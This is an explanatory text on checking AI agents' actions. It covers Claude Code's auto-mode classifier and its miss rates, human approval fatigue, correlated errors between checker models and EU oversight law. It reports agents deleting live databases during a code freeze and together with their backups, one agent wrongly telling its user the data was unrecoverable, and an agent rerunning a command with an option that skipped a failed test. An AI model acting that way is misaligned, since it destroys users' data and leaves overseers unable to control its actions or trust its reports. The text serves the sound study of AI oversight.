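The design makes it easier to see why the checker blocked an action, because each decision rests on a specific rule and fact. But if the model wrongly concludes that nobody is using contract_OLD, the checker will approve the deletion even if it applies its rules correctly.

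The paper also introduced a test set of 3,110 cases. The safe examples come from a web agent that completed its instructions while following every policy, and the labels list the policies relevant to each case. Testers can therefore measure both false alarms and misses, and tell whether a checker blocked an action for the right reason.

Anthropic has published more detailed error rates for a checker that many people use. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for the user's approval before running commands or changing files, unless the user had changed the settings. In 2026 the company introduced auto mode, which sorts proposed actions into three groups:

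- Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead. So do actions that the user has allowed in advance, unless the permission is broad enough to let the agent run any code it likes.
- Changes to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because users can review them through version control, which records each change.
- Everything else goes to a classifier, a second language model that decides whether to block it. This group includes typed commands and changes to files elsewhere.

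The classifier has two stages. The first answers only yes or no and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information at more length and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is rarely needed. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the effect on cost and delay as small.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. When Anthropic included the explanations and results, the classifier missed more overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve. The company thinks this is partly because the agent's framing influenced the classifier's decisions. When Anthropic also left out the user's messages, the classifier missed even fewer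 overeager actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The classifier's instructions treat anything the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent tried to delete a batch of them from the shared server. Auto mode should block this because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. By the same reasoning, it should block the deletion of contract_OLD, since the lawyer never named that file. But its decision would not take into account that someone had opened the file that afternoon, even if the agent had just looked up the date.

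Anthropic measured the classifier's errors on three sets of actions:

| | False alarms in 10,000 ordinary actions by staff | Misses in 52 real overeager actions | Misses in 1,000 artificial attempts to send out private data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The classifier blocks an action only if both stages flag it, so adding the second stage can only remove blocks. The second stage removed most of the false alarms but also let through more dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

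In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

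Requests that leave the user's permission unclear are therefore the hardest test. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test on 128 scenarios with ambiguous permissions, in which auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17% miss rate, because the testers chose ambiguous cases on purpose. It does suggest that the miss rate depends heavily on how clearly people write their requests. Many of the risky actions never reached the classifier because they were changes to files inside the project folder. If the legal folder were the file agent's project folder, the classifier would check a command to delete contract_OLD, but not an edit that replaced its contents with a blank page.

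Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes several later changes, including one to the checking of commands that could discard unsaved changes to code. The classifier now receives the current state of the project before such a command runs, which shows what the user would lose. The equivalent for the file agent would be to supply the opening date with every proposed deletion.

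### A trial run in a copy

Engineers can also let the agent delete contract_OLD in a copy of the company's files and see what breaks. If the legal department's index links to the contract, a test program could report the broken link. If nothing in the copy depends on the file, the deletion will look harmless, even though the client or the lawyers might need the contract for a court case next year.

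It takes fewer resources to have a language model predict what an action would do. Wang and colleagues describe ToolEmu, which simulates the results of an agent's actions in this way and includes 36 sets of tools and 144 test cases. They object that it assesses risks without preventing them. Engineers could fix that by adding a rule that blocks any action with a bad predicted result. Making the predictions reliable is harder, because a model can't account for the link to contract_OLD in the legal department's index if it has never seen that index.

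A copy is safe only if nothing the agent does there can affect the real system. Claude Code has offered a built-in sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent's tools can't reach the rest of the computer. Anthropic calls it safe but troublesome to maintain, because users have to configure each new ability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Trial runs therefore suit file operations much better than messages. The agent can test a deletion on a copy of a contract, but it can't test how a customer will react to an email without sending it.

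### Asking a person

The lawyer knows which version the client signed, so asking before deleting contract_OLD should work, but it is hard to get the lawyer to read the question. When Anthropic first described auto mode, it reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August 2026, they approved 97%.

Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To find out whether people notice the unsafe ones, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research company, to work with the agent on coding tasks. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.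 In 800 cases auto mode blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in six cases the tester refused one that auto mode allowed. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with a live database. Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, perhaps according to the work they were doing, and because a language model graded the harm. But both comparisons favored auto mode, and Anthropic made it the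 default for most individual and team subscribers that August. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

As of June 2026, about half of the people who ran Claude Code from the command line had created a rule that let some commands run without their approval, and most of these rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

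People seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3% of individual commands. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than danger, but they show that people do read plans. The file agent's morning list of doubtful files could also get more attention if it showed who last opened each file and when. An entry showing that a colleague opened contract_OLD at three o'clock is much easier to judge than a command with a long file path.

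When auto mode's classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can try something else, so a false alarm usually leads to one extra attempt. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system turns to the user, or ends the session if no user is available.

### Undoing the action

All these checks need someone or something to predict harm. *GoEX* (2024) proposed "post-facto" validation instead. The agent carries out its action, and the user then looks at the result and keeps it or rolls it back. Users don't have to predict what a command will do, because they can see its result. The proposal covered programs the agent writes, its use of tools and its requests to other online services.

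Some of these actions cannot be undone, so the paper paired undoing with "damage confinement", which means limiting how much harm an action can do. For instance, the company could give the file agent access to one department's folders at a time and not let it send email.

Later systems use the same idea more selectively. Auto mode relies on version control for changes inside the project folder and uses its classifier only for actions that might be harder to reverse. Some cloud companies delay deletions so that customers have a day or two to change their minds.

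Undoing a deletion works well for contract_OLD. If the agent moves the file to a recycle bin, the colleague will miss it the next morning and restore it. Nobody has to predict whether the deletion is a mistake, and a wrong one wastes a few minutes. Undoing works less well for a file like the yearly tax record, which nobody would miss in time. It also requires that the agent cannot destroy the backup along with the original, and that people know they can undo the deletion.

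### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reports, from Lemkin's social media posts, that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The deletion happened during a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that Replit's chief executive apologised.

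The agent's own account of the incident is much less reliable. In screenshots Lemkin posted, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and made a "catastrophic failure of judgment", according to SFist (2025). It wrote this afterwards, in reply to Lemkin's questions, and a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what led to the command. Many headlines nevertheless repeated the explanation as a confession. The agent also told Lemkin that nobody could recover the data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes, and that Lemkin seemed to have believed the agent.

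The screenshots also show that the agent wrote that it had ignored an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". Following this instruction would have given a human the chance to approve the changes, but it depended on the agent to ask. The freeze, whatever form it took, didn't stop the command either. A rule outside the agent that blocked all changes to the live database during a freeze would have prevented the deletion, however the agent interpreted its instructions.

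The 2026 case involved PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. In April, its founder Jeremy Crane wrote that the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single request to Railway, which hosted them. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

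Several checks were missing. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the mistake should have stayed in staging, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. But the agent had an access token, which works like a password, and its permissions also covered the live system. Railway's interface let one request erase a storage volume without confirmation. The backups were on the same volume as the data, so the request erased both.

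Crane's post is subtitled "It Confessed in Writing", but he put more weight on the surrounding systems than on the model's decision. That seems right, because the agent's written confession adds little to what the deletion shows, while engineers can check and fix the broad token, the missing confirmation and the location of the backups. A token that worked only in staging, a required confirmation from a person, or a backup stored elsewhere would alone have prevented most of the damage.

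Railway restored the data within days and extended its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. But Railway had at first indicated that it couldn't recover the database or the backups, and PocketOS had begun rebuilding what it could by hand. Being able to reverse an action doesn't prevent much of the disruption if nobody is sure the reversal will work.

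Both stories come mainly from the founders who lost the data, and neither company has published a full technical record of what its agent saw before acting. We therefore cannot tell whether either agent had a false belief about which system it was changing or was simply impulsive, but the missing checks would have mattered in both cases.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers also give models rules about when to stop. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the models it builds. The draft bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). It also ranks human control above finishing a task, and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around a rule (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*).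 The code is meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*), so there is no evidence yet of how well models would follow it.

Anthropic's instructions for auto mode put more emphasis on continuing the task. When the classifier blocks an action, Anthropic tells Claude to look for a safer way to do the job and not to try to get around the block. Anthropic has also made some actions impossible to approve in this mode, such as sending a company's code or passwords to an outside service. Users who want such an action have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

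For contract_OLD, the two policies might lead to the same result. An agent that can't delete the file could archive it, which is safer and probably satisfies the lawyer, or leave it alone and report that it did. The policies are harder to apply when a safer route and a workaround look alike. Suppose the agent moves the contract to a temporary folder that empties itself every Friday. The agent has complied with a rule against deleting files, but the contract will still be deleted. Anthropic gives an example of a more obvious workaround, in which a command to release new software failed a preliminary test and the agent ran it again with an option that skipped the test.

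Written principles can make such behaviour less common, but the model has to interpret them correctly each time, just as Replit's agent had to interpret the code freeze. A company that wants to protect its only signed contract should also give the file agent an account without permission to delete that file.

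## What happens when the checker is wrong?

An account that can't delete the signed contract is an action check that never misses, because it covers a single file and refuses every request to delete it, even a justified one. Like Turing's machine, a checker that has to judge all 200,000 files is bound to draw some false conclusions from limited evidence. The checker's designers can rule out misses by making it refuse whatever it can't prove safe, but it will then block many harmless actions. They can avoid both kinds of mistake only in a narrow domain that they can describe completely, such as the water tank.

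### Who checks the checker?

If an agent's actions need checking because the agent can be wrong, the checker's decisions seem to need checking too, and so do the second checker's. If every check needed another, no action would ever go ahead.

The regress can end because a checker can be much simpler than the proposer, and so easier to trust. To tidy the company's folders, the file agent has to work out what thousands of documents are for. A checker that allows a deletion only if a recent backup exists has to look up one fact. If its decision depended on three yes-or-no facts, there would be eight combinations, and an engineer could read through them all in a minute. The engineer would still have to check that the facts were right, for example by restoring a few backups, but wouldn't need another program to check the rule.

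Simple checkers can't answer questions such as whether the lawyer meant this draft or another one. Developers often give those questions to a second language model, which may be as complicated and error-prone as the first. The second model can still help if it makes mistakes in different cases than the first does.

### Counting misses and false alarms

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. A checker blocks 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly blocks 5% of the other 9,900. It therefore blocks 590 actions, 495 of them harmless, and misses 5 harmful ones.

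Only about one alarm in six is real, even though the checker is right 95% of the time about both harmful and harmless actions, because harmless actions are so much more common. If the agent improved until only 10 of its 10,000 actions were harmful, the same checker would raise about 509 alarms, and fewer than 2% of them would be real. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a study of how people review code written by AI, describes the "cry-wolf effect", in which people respond less to alarms after repeated false ones. A safer agent can therefore make its human reviewers less careful.

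A second checker, which also misses 5% of harmful actions, could examine everything the first one allowed. If its errors are independent of the first checker's, it will miss 5% of the 5 harmful actions that remain, or 0.25 on average. If it misses half of them, 2.5 are left, ten times as many.

Even with independent errors, each extra checker achieves less than the one before. Suppose a harmful action loses 200 points and wrongly blocking a harmless one loses 1 point, as in the file agent's rewards:

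| Checker | Further harmful actions stopped | Further harmless actions blocked | Net gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95 | 495 | 18,505 |
| Second | 4.75 | 470 | 480 |
| Third | 0.24 | 447 | −399 |

On these figures, the company should stop at two checkers. The second still makes mistakes, but adding a third would do more harm than good, so the regress ends there. If the second checker shares half of the first one's misses, it saves only 500 points, and its false alarms could cancel nearly all of that even before the company pays to run it.

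Engineers can also block an action only if two checkers both object, as Claude Code's two-stage classifier does. If their errors are independent, the two checkers together block about 25 harmless actions instead of 495, but miss almost 10 harmful ones instead of 5.

### When should a checker block an action?

Most checkers estimate how likely an action is to be harmful, and somebody has to decide how high the estimate must be before the checker blocks it. Call the probability of harm p, the cost of blocking a harmless action C, and the loss from allowing a harmful one L. Then

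expected loss from allowing = p × L

expected loss from blocking = (1 − p) × C

Blocking is better when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as

p > C / (C + L)

For the file agent, C is 1 and L is 200, so the checker should block a deletion if the chance of harm is above 1/201, or about 0.5%. This matches the 99.5% confidence the agent needed earlier.

The threshold depends on C and L, which differ greatly from one action to another. The values below are invented but not unreasonable:

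| Action | C | L | Block if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a file to another folder | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Delete a file that has no backup | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |
| Delete the only signed copy of a contract | 1 | 20,000 | 0.005% |
| Install an urgent security fix | 100 | 200 | 33% |

A single threshold of 0.5% would be wrong for three of these four actions. It would block a move with a 1% chance of harm, although allowing the move would lose 0.04 points on average and blocking it would lose 0.99. It would also allow the signed contract to be deleted at a 0.1% chance of harm, for an expected loss of 20 points.

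The same alarm can therefore call for different responses. Suppose the checker from the earlier example is equally accurate for every type of action, and each type is equally likely to be harmful. An action that sets off an alarm then has a 16% chance of being harmful, and one that doesn't has a chance of about 0.05%. The company should let the agent move files and install urgent fixes even after an alarm, and should block the deletion of the contract even without one.

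Choosing the values is partly a matter of opinion. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, set the loss from a false alarm at 1, from missing an action that needed approval at 5, and from missing one that should never run at 50. Those figures give thresholds of about 17% and 2%. Turan then had a language model label 125 agent actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one called only 45 safe. Human reviewers might disagree more or less, but a company still has to decide whose L to use.

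A checker can also refer an action to a person. Suppose that wrongly blocking a payment loses 50 points, wrongly allowing one loses 1,000, and asking a person who always judges correctly takes 5 points' worth of their time. The checker should allow the payment if the chance of harm is below 0.5%, block it if the chance is above 90%, and ask the person if it is in between. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft has argued for a similar policy of sending only high-impact or uncertain actions to human reviewers. But the range where asking is worthwhile shrinks quickly if the person makes mistakes, as it did in the off-switch game.

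### Do different models make different mistakes?

A second model is a good checker only if it doesn't share too many of the first one's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard of 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

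Models from the same company shared more of their errors, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. A model used to grade others usually scored weaker models too high, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. Replacing both the proposer and the checker with better models may therefore reduce the number of errors while making the remaining ones harder to catch.

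These percentages describe which wrong answer the models chose when both were wrong. An action checker only allows or blocks, so the relevant measure is how often two checkers are wrong about the same action. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) came closer to measuring this with a panel of nine language models. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The paper estimates that the panel carried as much information as 2.2 independent judges.

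Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two checkers both accept something false. If the checkers have error rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The first part is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. If two checkers each miss 5%, and the second misses half of what the first missed, their misses have a correlation of about 0.47.

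They tested pairs from 15 models, using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a judgement from a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. At these correlations, the two checkers in the example would both miss about 2.0 of the 100 harmful actions if they came from the same family and about 1.5 if they came from different families, compared with 0.25 if their errors were independent.

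In the actual tests, pairing models from different families made little difference to the share of false claims that both models accepted. With one kind of probe, the share was 9.8% for pairs within a family and 8.9% for pairs across families. With another, it was 8.4% within and 8.9% across. Gorbett and colleagues explain that pairs differed much more in accuracy than in correlation, so a company that chose a less accurate checker for variety could easily lose the benefit.

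A second checker can catch more of the first one's misses if it uses different evidence. In the example, a second checker that missed 30% of harmful actions for unrelated reasons would leave 1.5 misses, compared with 2.5 for a more accurate checker that shares half of the first one's misses. A short program that looks up when someone last opened a file might be such a checker, because it doesn't depend on how a model interprets the file's name.

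Shared errors are hard to measure in everyday use because two models that agree on a mistake look the same as two that agree on the truth. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial test that doesn't require knowing the right answers. The tester asks both models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share at least one error. Engineers could likewise ask two checkers whether a file has a backup and, separately, whether it has none. But the test can't detect a shared mistake if both models answer both questions wrong.

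### Can a model check its own work?

Having a model check itself takes the fewest resources, but the model would probably repeat most of its errors when checking. Early research was discouraging. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) cites a 2024 paper by Huang and colleagues titled *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. *CoVerRL* (2026) describes later approaches that give models outside feedback, train separate models as verifiers, or use reinforcement learning to teach a model to correct itself.

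More recent results are better but mixed. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) had models repeatedly check and revise their own reasoning. The revisions fixed more answers than they broke, but over successive rounds the models got worse at recognising correct answers among those still under review. For an action checker, that would mean more false alarms with every recheck. The paper also tried having the model list the facts its answer relies on, then work out each one again without seeing the answer.

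Hiding the original answer may help because models are lenient towards what they have just done. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate actions, including their own fixes for software bugs. When the fixes appeared in a new conversation, as though a user had submitted them, a working fix got a higher rating than a faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated a fix in the turn after writing it, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the fix in the same response.

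The bias was strongest for bad work, which is what a checker most needs to catch. In one test, a model had written code after following malicious instructions hidden in the project. It was five times as likely to approve that code if the code appeared as its own earlier work. Telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect by itself, and letting it reason for longer didn't reliably help. Khullar and colleagues warn that developers who test a checker on other models' actions may not notice the bias, because it is weak or absent there. The remedy is simple, since the software can send each proposed action to a fresh session.

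A checker based on the same model as the agent can still catch many harmful steps. *SEAM* (2026) tested computer-use models both as agents and as reviewers that saw the same screen. As reviewers, the models rejected most of the harmful steps. As agents, they carried out between 16% and 68% of the steps they rejected as reviewers, depending on the model and how much it reasoned. A separate review could have prevented those steps. But the models also carried out 75% to 95% of the harmful steps they approved as reviewers, so the review was least useful where the agent was most likely to do harm.

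### How well do people check?

Human approvers have information that no model has, but they also make mistakes. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds anchoring, where people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

The evidence for automation bias is weaker for experts than for the general public. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. In the four that found no bias, experts did tasks from their real work. A lawyer who checks a change to an important contract may therefore do better than these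 experiments suggest, at least for the first few requests.

Approval fatigue sets in when people face so many requests that they stop reading them. Anthropic's testers refused far fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for a slower version of this in 11,429 reviews of AI-written code by 400 people. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the code in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But Yu and colleagues didn't measure the quality of the AI's code, and if it improved, approving more of it with fewer comments was reasonable.

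Asking people to check fewer actions can be safer, because people tire. Turan simulated a reviewer who judges the first 25 actions perfectly and then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When the guard sent all 125 actions to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the 64% that looked riskiest, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. The rates are high because the actions were deliberately difficult, and the result depends on how quickly Turan assumed that people tire. An attacker could also exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious request among dozens of harmless ones.

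How well an approval step works also depends on what the approval prompt shows. Zhong and colleagues' collection of file accidents includes 105 reports in which the approval step was part of the problem. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. They give the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

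Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four designs for approval requests on 80 unpaid volunteers. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv, which sounds harmless, but it had copied the raw invoices into that file several steps earlier. Each volunteer used one design and judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

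| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

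Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two designs could be due to chance. Even with the best design, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

Suppose a person reviewed the 590 alarms from the earlier example and made errors at these rates. With the short description, they would approve about 52 of the 95 harmful actions, raising total misses from 5 to about 57, while the number of harmless actions blocked would fall from 495 to about 41. With the best design, there would be about 28 misses and 70 harmless actions blocked. The real results might be worse, since only one alarm in six is real, whereas half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe. Asking a person about every alarm therefore mainly helps get more work done, and it is less safe than blocking every action that raises an alarm.

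People can also make decisions in advance, before they are tired or in a hurry. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked about 60% of the seven. In a second group, a model referred doubtful actions to the participants. It referred all seven, but the participants approved 46% of them.

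A third group first wrote standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked only 40%. For 114 of their 140 rules they chose "ask me", which put off the decision, and when the agent asked, they said yes two times in three. For example, 59% of those it asked let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, compared with 35% of the people who reviewed every action individually. Yan counted an action as overreach if nobody had requested it, whether or not it was harmful. One of the seven overreaching actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people in every group allowed. The results therefore measure how firmly people hold an agent to its task more than how much harm they let through.

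The timing of questions can matter as much as their number. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared asking for confirmation during a long task with asking only at the end. The 48 participants finished 13.5% faster when the agent asked during the task, and 81% preferred this approach.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for the AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the official text as amended in July 2026. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

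- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse what it has done
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have confirmed it separately, although the law allows exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities. The evidence on anchoring supports separate confirmation, since a second person who sees the first one's answer is more likely to repeat it.

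None of this applies yet. Under amendments the European Union adopted in July 2026, Article 14 takes effect on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agent that tidies a company's files would probably not count as high-risk.

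Apart from the rule on identification, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action, and it sets no limit on how many harmful actions an overseer may miss. A 2025 legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argues that the law focuses too much on developers and doesn't adequately address the design and working conditions that cause automation bias. The experiments on approval support this criticism. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers made fewer mistakes when the request itself gave them more information, and a warning about automation bias would not have given them missing information such as the contents of report.csv.
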